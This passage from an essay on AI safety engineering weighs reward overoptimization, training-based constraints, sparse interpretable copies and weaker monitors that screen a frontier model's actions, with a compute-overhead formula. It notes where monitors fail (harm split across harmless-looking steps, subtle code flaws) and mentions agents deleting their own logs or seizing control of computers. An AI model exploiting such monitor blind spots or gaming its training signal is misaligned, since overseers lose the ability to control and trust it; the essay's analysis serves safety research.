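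But Sutton's examples had a reliable score, which alignment lacks. The rules of Go determine who won. Developers have no such measure of whether a model is honest about matters they can't check, and extra compute can make a model better at satisfying a flawed measure. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against a learned stand-in for human preferences. As training continued, the stand-in's score kept rising while the score it was meant to predict eventually fell. Larger stand-ins reduced the problem, so extra compute helped when it went into the stand-in but eventually hurt when it went into training against it. This problem is the best argument for keeping some constraints that don't depend on a score, even if they are inelegant and fixed in advance.

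### Avoiding dependence on one architecture

Developers can put a constraint into the training data or the loss, where it works with almost any architecture. The record suggests such constraints are easier to keep but weaker. Wang's plain networks learned rotational symmetry well when training covered every orientation, but failed badly on orientations it left out. Safety training has the same gap, because developers can't safely collect examples of a model that has a real opportunity to seize control of their computers. Penalties on suspicious reasoning may also make the written reasoning less faithful.

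Developers could train a separate, readable copy of a commercial model without changing the model itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' bridges between sparse and ordinary models are an early version of this approach. Only the copy would need the extra compute that sparse training requires, and the copy can be small. If a sparse model takes 100 times as much compute as an equally capable ordinary model, a sparse copy as capable as an ordinary model trained on a thousandth of the frontier compute budget would take a tenth of that budget. The copy would also be far less capable than the model it is meant to explain, so it could probably cover only narrow behaviours. The approach fails if the commercial model's dangerous behaviour depends on something the copy leaves out.

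A constrained monitor can also watch an unconstrained model, which is how LawZero expects people to use Scientist AI first. It would estimate the risk of each action that a model such as Claude or Gemini proposes, and block the action if the risk was too high. The added compute, as a share of what the main model uses, is

overhead = k × s × f

where k is the monitor's compute multiplier, s is the compute an ordinary monitor of the same ability would use relative to the main model, and f is the fraction of actions it checks. With k = 10, s = 0.01 and f = 1, the overhead is 10%. Building the main model under the same constraint would add 900%.

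The saving comes from using a monitor much weaker than the model it watches. This can work if recognising a harmful action is easier than planning one, which is often true, as when an agent tries to delete its own logs. It may not be true when the harm lies in the combined effect of many harmless-looking steps, or in a subtle flaw in code. Checking each action before it happens also takes time, so Gwern's point about human reviewers applies to slow monitors too.

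Of the three approaches, the monitor seems the most likely to survive competition, because a developer can add one without giving up an architecture or a training method. But the developer can remove it just as easily, the way Stockfish's developers eventually removed their old evaluation. A monitor will probably last longer only where the developer would lose an important customer or the legal right to sell the model by removing it.
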